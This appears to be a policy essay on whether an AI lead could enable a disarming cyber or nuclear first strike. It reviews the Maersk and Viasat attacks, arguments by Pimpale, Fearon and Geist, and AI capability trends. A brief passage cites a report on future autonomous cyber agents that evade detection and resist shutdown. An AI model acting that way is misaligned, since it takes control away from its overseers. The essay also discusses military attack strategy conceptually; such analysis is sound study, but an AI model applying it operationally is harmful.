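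In 2017 the shipping company Maersk found that backup servers gave it almost no protection against a flaw they all shared. That June, Russian military hackers hid destructive code in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and the code spread to companies around the world. Maersk kept about 150 copies of the data that governed its network, on servers that backed each other up. The code wiped every copy except one in Ghana, which a power cut had happened to disconnect. Maersk flew the surviving data to Britain and rebuilt its network in about ten days.

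Relying on a shared flaw is risky for the attacker too. If B finds and patches it the week before the strike, A loses its attack on every system at once. But an attacker who wants to disable everything at once would rather take that risk than rely on 200 separate successes, so the question for any real target is how much its parts have in common.

### Viasat, February 2022

Early on 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe stopped working. They connected customers, including the Ukrainian military, to KA-SAT, a broadband network owned by the American company Viasat. That May the United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

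According to Viasat, the attackers got in through a badly configured remote-access device, reached the part of the network that controlled the modems, and sent commands that overwrote essential data in the modems' memory. Because the modems all took instructions from the same place, the attackers did not need thousands of separate flaws.

But the attack did not touch the satellite, and Viasat said that the modems were not permanently unusable. Replacing them was often quicker than restoring them, and within about five weeks the company had shipped nearly 30,000 new ones to its distributors. In Germany, some 5,800 wind turbines lost their remote monitoring but went on generating electricity. In the terms of American doctrine, the attackers disrupted the modems and degraded the larger systems that used them. If Kyiv had fallen in the first days, as many people in Moscow and Washington expected,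 the modems would have been out for the whole war, and disrupting them would have had much the same effect as destroying them.

How much the outage hurt the Ukrainian army is less certain. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, spoke in March 2022 of a huge loss of communications at the start of the war. That September he said the military effect had been smaller than people had inferred from his remark, because the army relied mainly on landlines and kept the satellite link as a backup. His later statement is not conclusive, since a government at war has reasons to play down its weaknesses. But Ukrainian commanders clearly went on giving orders.

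Ukraine also found a substitute quickly. On 26 February its digital minister publicly asked Elon Musk for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and the first terminals arrived two days later. Thousands more followed, and Starlink became the main link for many units at the front. It used different satellites, modems and software, so attackers could not use the KA-SAT flaw against it. But dependence on Starlink created a new shared weakness. In July 2025 a fault in SpaceX's own software took the service down worldwide for about two and a half hours, and Ukrainian units along the front lost their connections at the same time.

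The Viasat attack was aimed at communications, a conventional target, so it tests Mitre's idea only indirectly. Lohn sees hacking's modest role in the invasion as some support for the view that it offers attackers less than people used to believe. Russia also did little to stop Ukraine hacking back. Two days after the modems failed, the Ukrainian government called for volunteers to join an "IT Army", and people in many countries began knocking Russian websites offline from their own computers. A strike on Ukraine's networks could not have disarmed the volunteers, since most had not yet joined and many were not in Ukraine. Most of the harm they did was a nuisance that Russia could ignore.

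## Whether a cyber strike could remove nuclear retaliation

Mitre's example leaves out nuclear forces, so a claim about them needs its own argument. Russia could ignore Ukraine's volunteer hackers, but no government could ignore a few surviving nuclear missiles. In an interview released in March 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to escape nuclear retaliation. An attacker could destroy all the enemy's weapons, cut the links its leaders use to order a launch, or shoot down whatever it fires. Hacking would mainly help with the second.

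### Six requirements and what they cost

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has made the most detailed case that a large AI lead could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six things an attacker must manage at the same time:

1. prevent the victim from launching on warning, which means firing when sensors detect an attack and before any warhead lands;
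2. find and sink its missile submarines;
3. find and destroy its mobile launchers, which are trucks that carry missiles;
4. destroy its missile silos;
5. shoot down the missiles that survive;
6. overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

Pimpale thinks cost, not physics, has put these out of reach. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the engineering and paperwork behind military hardware and make it about ten times cheaper. Only the country with the best AI would get the lower prices.

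He illustrates the effect with a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. Missile defence is uneconomic at those prices. It would become economic if interceptors cost $100,000, but that is a hundredfold fall in price. The tenfold fall that Pimpale forecasts would only bring the interceptor's price down to the missile's, and the defender would still need more than one interceptor per missile on average because some miss.

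Pimpale bases the tenfold figure partly on the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for nothing, a rocket would still cost between a third and a half of what it costs now. A tenfold cut would also require production to become three to five times cheaper. He expects savings there too. A star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is pointing, can sell for over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. This argument is good for delicate instruments made in small numbers but weaker for propellant and steel.

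### Minutes of delay

In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale describes how the attack might go. State A strikes without warning in peacetime, when state B keeps its bombers and mobile launchers at known bases and has only a handful of missile submarines at sea. A's submarines fire missiles from near B's coast on low, fast paths, and these can hit any inland target within about ten minutes. In that time B has to detect the launch, pass on the warning, work out what is happening, authorise a response, transmit the order and get its missiles clear of their silos. Pimpale thinks B's leaders would need at least fifteen minutes just to assess the situation and order a counterstrike.

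A cyber attack helps the attacker by slowing the defender's response. With AI that finds software flaws quickly, the attacker might corrupt the defender's warning data, delay the launch order, or make officers doubt their own computers. Pimpale thinks the attacker probably could not hack the warning systems outright. He also calls cyber attack the hardest of the attacker's delaying tools to guarantee, because the defender might notice the probing and go on alert. Winter-Levy similarly says that cyber attack "buys time".

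A few minutes can decide whether a missile leaves its silo, but they matter much less to a submarine commander, who can retaliate a week later. The attacker therefore has to find the submarines. Pimpale proposes satellites whose radar would detect their wakes, lasers that reach about 200 metres down in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow each submarine once it is found. He concedes that none of these would be enough alone. Missile defence would have to intercept missiles launched by any forces the attack missed. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors for this purpose, each with a 55 per cent chance of success, and his plan might need thousands on the ground and around 100,000 in orbit.

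In the strongest case for disarming a nuclear state, hacking helps with only the first of six tasks. The rest depends on satellites, drones, missiles and interceptors, which A would have to build and launch. Pimpale thinks A could hide some of this work, for example by putting radar on communications satellites, but doubts it would stay secret. He estimates that A would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead. This plan looks more like the slower shift in power through adoption that Mitre describes than like his sudden wonder weapon.

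### Broken links and isolated systems

James Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues is the fullest reply that RAND has published. Fearon finished it before Pimpale's 2026 article appeared, but it covers most of the same ground. He concludes that AGI is unlikely to give anyone high confidence in a disarming strike against a state with "well-postured" nuclear forces, meaning forces arranged so that some would survive.

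Fearon's first premise is that the loss of command links is temporary. If state A disables state B's communications, B's engineers will repair them, so A would also have to bomb B's weapons or overthrow its government. Damage from sabotaging the weapons themselves might last longer, and he cites Stuxnet, the program that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. But Stuxnet broke perhaps 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges, and Iran replaced them within months.

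Some nuclear forces can also retaliate without orders from the capital. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which its commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. An attacker cannot know whether the letter orders retaliation. Russia has Perimeter, a Soviet system better known as Dead Hand. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to retaliate automatically if the leadership appeared to be dead. Pimpale thinks it only passes launch authority to officers in a bunker, because Soviet planners considered full automation and found the risk of accidental war too great. Either way, cutting Moscow off from its forces might still lead to retaliation.

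If this premise holds, a strike that uses hacking alone would fail. It is a weaker objection to Pimpale's argument, which requires B's command system to falter only while the warheads are in flight.

Fearon's second premise is that B can isolate its nuclear systems from other networks. He thinks nuclear states must already do this to a significant degree and would do it more rigorously if they feared AGI. For links that have to use radio, he suggests strong encryption combined with random codes printed on paper. He is partly guessing, writing that he "would be surprised if there were not clever ways" to make such links impenetrable. Paper codes would stop A from forging an order to B's submarines but wouldn't prevent jamming.

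Malware can also reach computers with no internet connection, as Stuxnet did, probably on USB drives. Pimpale adds that much nuclear command software is old and that AI might help spies identify disgruntled former contractors. Winter-Levy puts more weight on variety than on isolation. The American system has more than 150 component systems, according to Lalwani, and Winter-Levy expects nuclear states to run several networks on different frequencies and software, with some parts that are barely digital. Variety is probably the better protection, because it leaves attackers without a shared flaw to exploit and limits the access one bribed contractor can give them.

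### Thousands of steps and no rehearsal

Even with B's links down, A has to destroy submarines, launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same moment. Fearon's third premise is that this takes thousands of uncertain steps involving sensors, missiles and the people in between. Replacing those people with machines would add more hardware and software that could fail. Missing one target would also be worse here than missing one hacking team, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's figure.

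B can make A's task longer at modest cost by building decoys or by hiding weapons on the seabed or in A's own territory. Fearon passes on Andrew Lim's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could station missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them.

The fourth premise is that A cannot test the attack. Fearon contrasts a first strike, which happens only once, with a national air traffic system, which is also very complex but which engineers can run every day and fix when it fails. A could simulate the strike, but the simulation would depend on assumptions about B that A cannot check. An AGI might write a better simulation, but A's leaders would struggle to tell whether it was better or just more convincing.

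This problem is worse for malware. A would again have to practise on copies. Winter-Levy points out that secrecy would limit how closely a copy could match a nuclear command network, and that B might mistake a trial on the real network for the start of a war. Stuxnet's makers reportedly rehearsed on centrifuges of the same design as Iran's, an old model that several countries had owned, but an attacker could not buy a Russian launch system to rehearse on.

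There are two objections to this premise. A can test many of the parts, for example by firing missiles on a range and trying its sensors on its own submarines. No state has ever tested its retaliation in full either, yet governments believe in it. But A needs more confidence in its plan than B needs in its deterrent, because B's deterrent works as long as A cannot rule out retaliation.

Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with total certainty. She doubts that a president would accept this without question, let alone act on it.

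Percentages can mislead here because they can refer to either the chance of destroying every weapon or the share of weapons destroyed. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying everything takes a one-in-twenty risk of nuclear retaliation, but one that is sure of destroying 95 per cent of the weapons faces almost certain retaliation. Pimpale cites a Pentagon estimate that China had about 600 warheads in 2025, so a strike that destroyed 95 per cent of them would leave 30. Winter-Levy gives the example of 90 per cent, which would leave 60, and says that the result for the United States would be "absolutely devastating".

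### The Calvinball objection

Fearon accuses some writers on AGI of playing Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. He illustrates this with an imaginary exchange in which his opponent keeps giving AGI new abilities. If AGI could hack into a nuclear command system, Fearon replies, a state could isolate the system. If AGI could get around that by brainwashing or blackmailing the people who run it, he admits that he has no answer, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be even one of the five worst problems. If AGI built a perfect missile shield, a state could smuggle its bombs in, as criminals smuggle drugs. To the suggestion that AGI could detect all the smuggling, he replies, "That would really be something."

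Fearon argues that if AGI might have any power that physics allows, no policy makes sense. Governments could not protect themselves against infinitely many threats, so their only rational course would be to destroy all AI research everywhere, by force if necessary. Winning the race would not reassure anyone either, because nobody could trust their own leaders with such power. Fearon thinks it is more useful to ask what AGI could not do. For example, it could not travel faster than light, or know which way a general will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private.

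The objection works against anyone who answers each countermeasure by assuming a new superpower, but not against Pimpale, who names existing technologies, gives prices for some of them, and assumes AI that works like a tireless colleague and need not be superintelligent. The argument against him has to rest on Fearon's third and fourth premises.

### What computers cannot work out

In his 2023 book *Deterrence under uncertainty*, RAND researcher Edward Geist makes a different argument, based on theoretical computer science. He disputes the idea that enough sensors and AI would show a commander everything on the battlefield, including the enemy's hidden nuclear forces. Fearon says he generally agrees with Geist.

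In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book, Lin (2025) separates two problems. The first is that data may be false, because B can plant disinformation and sensors can break. To decide which reports to ignore, A needs a theory of which ones are unreliable, and more reports of equally doubtful quality cannot provide it.

The second strand is computational complexity, the study of how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Suppose A's satellites photograph a region three times, and each picture shows twenty identical trucks. To follow every truck, A has to work out which truck in the first picture is which in the second and third, and it has to finish before the trucks move again. There are about 6 × 10^36 ways to match them. A computer that checked a billion billion of these every second would need about 190 billion years. Real systems do not check them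 all, because roads and speed limits rule out most matches. But computer scientists know of no method that is both exact and fast in every such case, and each new picture or decoy makes the problem bigger.

Fearon reads Geist as showing that we can be certain AGI will never combine sensor data well enough for a splendid nuclear strike. Lin is more cautious, noting that the result holds for the worst possible battlefield, which a commander may never meet, and that a computer may quickly find an approximate answer when finding the exact one is infeasible. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), a general paper on the limits of AI, also concedes that much of AI consists of rules of thumb for problems that are intractable in the worst case, but adds that these have limits too. Winter-Levy mentions Geist's argument but says he is not sure he would go that far.

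Approximate answers are of limited use to A, because a disarming strike fails even if A's map is right about 95 of 100 launchers. But A does not need to know exactly where a truck is. In most unclassified models of such a strike, Winter-Levy says, the attacker bombards the whole area where the launcher might be, so AI that shrinks the area helps even if it never finds the truck. And if B's trucks are all parked at their bases, as Pimpale assumes, A has hardly any matching to do. Geist's argument is strongest when B has had time to disperse its forces.

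It also concerns finding weapons and gives little protection against hacking. One usable flaw may be enough to start an intrusion into B's command network, which does not require a complete picture of a battlefield. Finding one flaw in a large program is easier than proving that it has none.

In any case, B would take countermeasures, and Geist thinks AI would help most with these. Lin explains that B has the advantage there because it knows its own forces and can test tricks against its own simulated attacks, while A has to plan without knowing which tricks B has chosen. Karadeniz (2025) notes in another review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, that the book's fifth chapter introduces "fog-of-war machines", a phrase Mitre and Predd also use for one of their wonder weapons. Pimpale replies that A's better AI would let it answer each countermeasure faster than B could produce the next. That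 may be true of new submarines, but it is less obviously true of netting over roads or dummy trucks, and Pimpale himself says that defenders can build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly.

Geist returned to the subject with Alvin Moon in a 2025 RAND working paper, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*. RAND circulates working papers to invite comment, and this one is described in its subtitle as a "preliminary framework". Fearon cites it for two sources of limits on AGI, computational complexity and the laws of physics. Such limits apply to any machine, which makes them a good answer to Calvinball. But they are loose, and Fearon says that his own list of bounds is not at all tight and could not be. Seawater absorbs most radio waves regardless of computing power, but this does not settle whether a fleet of drones could follow a dozen submarines.

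### The conventional exception

Fearon is less confident about conventional war. He imagines a state whose AGI finds every enemy implant in its own networks and at the same time disables the enemy's command, communications and targeting systems. This "could greatly empower conventional operations, at least in the short run". He does not know whether the scenario is realistic, or whether the victim would notice in advance.

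That is close to the strike Mitre described, but Fearon sees a limit to what it could win. He argues that nuclear weapons have turned great-power conflicts from wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, into auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing a conventional war can still bid. His example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of America's population and a minuscule economy, but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. An AGI-equipped attacker might therefore seize marginal territory, but could not safely march on a nuclear rival's capital.

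Fearon expects that war would become slightly less likely if both sides had such AI. Neither could be sure that the other had not already broken into its systems, and commanders who do not trust their own equipment are slower to start wars.

### Partial success and smaller arsenals

A disarming strike might matter even if it fell well short of complete. For decades the US government has pursued damage limitation, on the theory that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Most academic theorists reply that no goal is worth either loss. Winter-Levy regards this disagreement as a political one that technology cannot settle.

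Fearon's auction model shows why partial success could matter in a crisis. If state A expects to lose two cities instead of twenty, it can bid higher, and state B knows this. A might then win a dispute without firing anything. Fearon accepts that AGI could improve the odds of a first strike. He guesses that a premeditated attack would remain unlikely, and worries more that each side will fear the other going first. He proposes making retaliatory forces better able to survive an attack, which he thinks states can do, though an arms race brings its own dangers.

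The Cold War provides evidence for both sides of this argument. Pimpale reports that a secret US study in 1983 found, on generous assumptions, that the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The US Navy was also tracking much of the Soviet missile submarine fleet. So a state can gain a large advantage even over a superpower. Winter-Levy agrees that there were such periods of advantage but says they never came close to allowing a completely disarming strike, and no president tried one. He thinks AI could create new ones if a state gained its advantage faster than its rivals adapted. The hardest to detect would be a sudden improvement in analysing intelligence that the state already collects, because a rival's satellites would have nothing new to photograph.

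Smaller arsenals are a more serious problem for Fearon's argument. Suppose a first strike destroys nine-tenths of a country's warheads. If North Korea has about 50, five survive, and the United States could fire eight of its 44 interceptors at each. With Pimpale's 55 per cent success rate, and if the interceptors fail independently, the chance that any warhead gets through is under 1 per cent. China would have 60 left, and firing all 44 interceptors would stop about 24. The North Korean figure is too optimistic, because a decoy that fools one interceptor would probably fool all eight. Still, an attack that would be suicidal against China might look survivable against North Korea, which Fearon uses to show how much protection a few weapons give.

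He does add the condition that North Korea's forces must be able to survive a first strike. A poor country may find that hard, and an attacker would have fewer separate command networks to break into. The New York Times reported in 2017 that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme in 2014. Many test launches failed in the following years, although nobody outside government could tell how many were sabotaged. North Korea flew its first intercontinental missiles later in 2017.

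Horowitz (2026) thinks states that doubt their ability to retaliate are also more likely to build AI into their nuclear forces in ways that could speed up escalation, though he stresses that it is early to judge.

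## How large a jump in capability the claim assumes

Mitre's sudden cyber strike and Pimpale's slow plan for disarming a nuclear state both depend on one country having much better AI than its rivals. Writers on the subject measure this lead in different units, so it is hard to say how large it would have to be.

### A million programmers

Mitre began his Senate testimony by asking what the US government would do if, in the next few years, a leading AI company announced a forthcoming model that could replicate the work of a million programmers "at the touch of a button". In this hypothetical, each would be as capable as the top 1 per cent of human programmers.

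The world probably has 20 to 40 million professional programmers, so the top 1 per cent is 200,000 to 400,000 people. Mitre's model would supply several times that many, all working for one owner.

Most of this gain would come from having more programmers. Each artificial programmer would be no better than people who already exist, though it would not need to sleep. Sytsma (2026) points out in the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* that an AI running all week works about 4.2 times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week. About 240,000 copies could therefore match the hours of a million people.

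Extra programmers help most with work that many people can share, such as searching a large program for flaws. They help less when an intruder has to wait for an administrator to log in or has no copy of the target to practise on.

Mitre thinks such a model could significantly disrupt "the current cyber offense-defense balance". That compares a future attacker with today's defenders, but in the hypothetical the company announces the model before releasing it. Defenders would therefore get some warning, and the American government could set the same million programmers to fixing flaws. Mitre does not say whether any rival has something similar.

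He also never says that these programmers could carry out the splendid first strike he introduces a few sentences later. That strike requires a capability "so proficient" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that no retaliation is possible, and a million very good programmers might not reach that level of skill.

### A hundred million Turings

Goldstein and Salib (2025) imagine a much bigger jump in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, a commentary at the Institute for Law and AI. They write that a country with AGI could "throw 100 million Alan Turings at its adversaries' cyber defenses". That is a hundred times Mitre's number, and each worker has the ability of a founder of computer science.

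They introduce the image with the words "If only one country today had AGI". So the jump happens at once, the owner has no competitor, and the defenders have only the protection they had in early 2025. Given those premises, the owner would unsurprisingly win a conventional war. The 100 million Turings are a figure of speech, and they do not work out how much hardware that many would need. The real Turing relied on a steady supply of intercepted German messages, and breaking Enigma on a large scale eventually took some 200 machines.

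Goldstein and Salib doubt that AGI could easily disarm a nuclear power, even with this army of geniuses. They complain that people too often assume "arbitrarily powerful, even godlike, AIs", much as Fearon complains about Calvinball. But they think the more common mistake is to underrate how much AI could change.

### Seven orders of magnitude

The largest estimate comes from Richard Danzig, who was Navy Secretary under President Clinton and sits on RAND's board. His 2025 RAND paper on AI and cybersecurity, subtitled *The Fierce Urgency of Now*, reportedly puts the gain in useful intelligence at seven orders of magnitude, or a factor of ten million.

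It is not obvious what a ten-million-fold gain in capability would look like. If the whole gain were in speed, an AI could do a year's work in about three seconds. If it were all in the number of hackers, ten would become 100 million, which is also Goldstein and Salib's figure. Neither gain would necessarily let the AI find an attack that none of the original ten could have found with enough time.

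Danzig gives a smaller example in *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in July 2025. He had spent six months on his paper when a colleague sent him one on a related topic that an AI had written in about six minutes, roughly 40,000 times faster. Danzig thought his own was better but "not in a different league".

Danzig does not expect a single jump, despite the size of his number. He told the interviewers that he is sceptical about the concept of AGI, and described AI as a "continuous revolution" whose progress is "spiky", meaning fast at some tasks and slow at others. He thinks being first in cyber brings a "significant but perishable" advantage.

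In Danzig's account, a state could gain a lead without any secret breakthrough. Once a model is public, whichever state adopts it fastest can patch its own software and plant implants in other people's before the others are ready. It could lose that lead as soon as the others had patched their own software. Danzig cites the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi as examples of how quickly followers now appear.

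### Turning a jump into a weapon

To produce the weapon Mitre describes, a jump in AI would have to come suddenly, have extreme effects on security, and reach its users before rivals caught up. The first two conditions are part of what makes something a wonder weapon, and the third follows from his emphasis on adoption.

Adoption may be the hardest of these for a cyber force. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a RAND essay, asks why states have long called cyber weapons strategic but have nearly always used them tactically. He answers that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, work within complicated secrecy rules, and assemble enough experts. He expects AI to change all three, "though not equally", and to make cyber operations considerably more useful as strategic weapons.

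Mitre's million programmers would solve the shortage of experts. They could make effects somewhat easier to predict by running more tests, but the tests would still depend on what spies knew about the target. They would do little about secrecy, because somebody would still have to clear a private company's model to run on classified networks.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) adds that AGI would bring a state power only if it could perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and that turning it into power could sometimes prove unworkable. It also advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first. Beijing would presumably do the same, so the first country to build AGI could not count on being the only one to have it for long.

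### Where to draw the threshold

*Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) is a RAND report for officials who have to decide what to do as AI gets better at hacking. It looks at how far a system can act without a person (autonomy), whether it can plan and revise its plan (reasoning), and whether it can operate other software (tool use). The report is concerned with systems that can "plan and execute" offensive operations, so its threshold depends on what a system does rather than how many experts it equals.

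Much of the framework consists of questions to guide decisions about diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, trade, the armed forces, intelligence and work with companies. Hodgson and colleagues call the precise capabilities and their timing "unknown" but think policymakers should still expect malicious actors to use AI in cyberattacks. They recommend more wargames, more AI expertise in government and tougher infrastructure, none of which depends on a sudden jump in capability.

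OpenAI has set a more specific threshold. It rates a model "High" for cybersecurity if the model can develop working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. According to Just Security, an online forum on law and security, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach that level.

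*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a more capable agent, one that could run an entire operation without meaningful human direction, set up its own infrastructure, steal passwords, evade detection and resist attempts to shut it down. According to Just Security, such agents could be technically feasible before 2030.

Part of the assumed jump has already happened. Booz Allen (2026), a consultancy that sells cyber services to the US government, reports that a leading model can now carry out every stage of an attack on a real network by itself, a large advance on AI that only assisted hackers. But a disarming strike would have to do this on every network that matters at the same time.

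These thresholds measure whether a system can do a task, but whether a first strike would succeed depends on how one state's systems compare with another's. Two states could cross the same threshold in the same month without either being able to disarm the other.

### Whether a lead grows or fades

Sytsma's report comes closest to testing how a lead might develop. Sytsma models two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, adoption and hardware. The leader gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, after which its initial advantages fade. Sytsma runs the model thousands of times with randomly drawn assumptions to see whether the income gap closes or keeps widening over 20 years.

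The technology gap follows this equation:

Δẋ = φ + λΔx + βΔz

Here Δx is the gap in AI quality (on a logarithmic scale), Δẋ is its yearly rate of change, φ is the head start, and βΔz is what the leader learns from using AI more widely. The most important term is λ, which determines whether the gap shrinks or causes itself to grow.

Suppose the leader's AI is 65 per cent better when its head start ends, and that the learning term is zero. With λ at −0.30, the fastest catch-up Sytsma tries, the gap halves in 2.3 years and the leader's AI is then 28 per cent better. With λ at +0.50, the gap doubles in 1.4 years, making the leader's AI 2.7 times as good.

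A positive λ represents AI that speeds up AI research. To set its upper limit, Sytsma starts from an estimate that software progress already equals a doubling of available computing power every six months. He then assumes that automated research makes this progress three to six times faster, that half of the progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after others imitate it. With a fourfold speed-up, the formula gives 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4, or about 0.5.

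We can put a real speed-up into the same formula. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI is accelerating research at the AI company Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimates progress there is about twice as fast as it used to be, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They calculate that AI accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. On Sytsma's assumptions, that makes λ about 0.12, so a lead would take nearly six years to double. Even this assumes that only the leader has such AI.

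The evidence for the estimate is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.

Sytsma finds that some leads fade and others compound into extreme dominance. A lead can compound even if AI does not improve itself, because a bloc that uses AI widely learns from it and can spend the extra income on more hardware. The follower does much better if it responds while the gap is small. Sytsma calls dominance a robust possibility but not inevitable. The share of runs that end in dominance is not the probability of dominance, because it depends heavily on the range of assumptions. For example, he draws λ evenly from −0.30 to +0.50, so the lead reinforces itself from the start in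 five draws out of eight.

Sytsma's simulations are limited as evidence about the cyber strike mainly because he chooses the length of the head start. They estimate what might follow from a six-month lead but don't test whether anyone will have one. They also measure income over years, and a state could become far richer than its rival without being able to disarm it.

Sytsma's inputs include build times of 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres and 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories. A state can copy a model in minutes, but each running copy needs a computer. Unless the state takes over machines already in use, it can reach a million programmers only as fast as it can build new facilities.

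### Skill and number by late 2026

METR also measures AI models by their "time horizon", the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons had reached up to 27 hours on software tasks with checkable answers, and were doubling about every 3.6 months.

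This brings the skill in Mitre's hypothetical much nearer. According to Withers, a sophisticated cyber operation takes thousands of hours of labour. If the trend continued, models would reach tasks of 2,000 hours in about 22 months, or the autumn of 2028. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's method and found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. An error of that size in the horizon would move the date by only about four months.

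Whether the tasks resemble real work matters more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the forecast horizons were 33 times longer than the actual horizon at OpenAI and 41 times longer than at Google. A foreign military network is probably at least as messy a setting as an office where colleagues cooperate.

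METR found a similar weakness in tasks that require judgement. Its staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Part of hacking is easy to check, since an exploit either gets in or does not. But an attacker has no automatic test for whether it has found every enemy implant, and a disarming strike depends on finding them all.

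A model that succeeds half the time is already very useful for breaking in, because ten independent attempts to find a flaw give it a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In the strike itself, each attack gets only one try, and in the earlier example with 200 targets it needed to work about 99.95 per cent of the time.

AI has also made many more people capable of hacking. In an earlier RAND study, participants generally struggled with offensive cyber tasks even with AI's help, and the benefit of that help was not statistically significant. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that AI as of April 2026 had made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. That is a large change in a short time, but the gain went to anyone with access to the models.

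### One state alone, overnight

Mitre's button also implies that the owner's advantage is immediate and that nobody else has one. The evidence for this is much weaker. Booz Allen finds meaningful offensive capabilities in both American and Chinese models. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* concludes that, by most assessments, China either already has models like the best American ones for cyber work or will develop them in slightly less than a year.

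A lead of a few months can still be large if progress is fast enough. The NonZero Newsletter estimates that the United States is seven months ahead of China. If China follows the same path and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, American models could handle tasks nearly four times as long as Chinese ones. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the same lead would mean tasks about fifteen times as long. So one state could gain a big advantage without any single dramatic breakthrough, though nobody has shown how big it must be to overwhelm a prepared defender.

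Lifland and colleagues expect progress to speed up. They forecast that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development, an AI company will have AI researchers so good that it would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using the AI ones. The most bullish of the forecasters had previously given this only a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

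The length of task that public models can handle took 20 months and nearly five doublings to grow from one hour to 27, so the public record shows no overnight jump so far. But METR's November figures cover only public models, and a company or government could be holding back something better. At the current pace, a model kept secret for six months would handle tasks about three times as long as the best public model could when the secret one was finished, but public models would have advanced about as far by then.

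## What CNAS and CSET say about cyber offence and defence

Withers, in his analysis for CNAS, and Lohn, in his two papers for CSET, ask whether AI will make attacking computer systems easier relative to defending them. Neither describes a cyberattack that removes a rival's ability to retaliate. That would be a different and stronger claim, and the size of one state's lead in AI matters most to people who accept it. A reader who knows RAND's example could easily mistake a warning that the balance may tip towards attackers for support of that claim.

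### How a balance can tip without disarming anyone

The idea of an offence-defence balance comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that war is more likely when attacking is easier than defending. On land, defenders usually have the advantage, and as a rule of thumb an invader needs three soldiers for each defender. Many people believe that attackers usually have the advantage in cyberspace, though Lohn found no consensus. Withers compares the resources attackers and defenders need to succeed, and adds that the balance varies from one pair of opponents to another.

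Lohn doubts that a single balance between cyber offence and defence is worth defining, because money, damage and the risk of war can give different answers. In his shorter brief, he imagines AI making every kind of cyber activity much cheaper. Defenders spend more than attackers, so they would save more. But attackers might use their savings to launch more attacks, which might steal more data while knocking out fewer critical systems. Whether this counts as a shift towards attack depends on the measure used.

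If AI makes attacks cheaper for both states, it can become harder for either to disarm the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that states A and B each have 200 systems for hacking the other, as in the earlier example, and that each system can shut down one company. If A strikes first and disables 95 per cent of B's systems, the ten that survive can shut down ten companies. Now suppose AI makes attacks ten times cheaper for both states, so that each system can shut down ten companies. After the same first strike, B's ten surviving systems can shut down a hundred. To limit the retaliation to ten companies, A would have to disable 199 of the 200.

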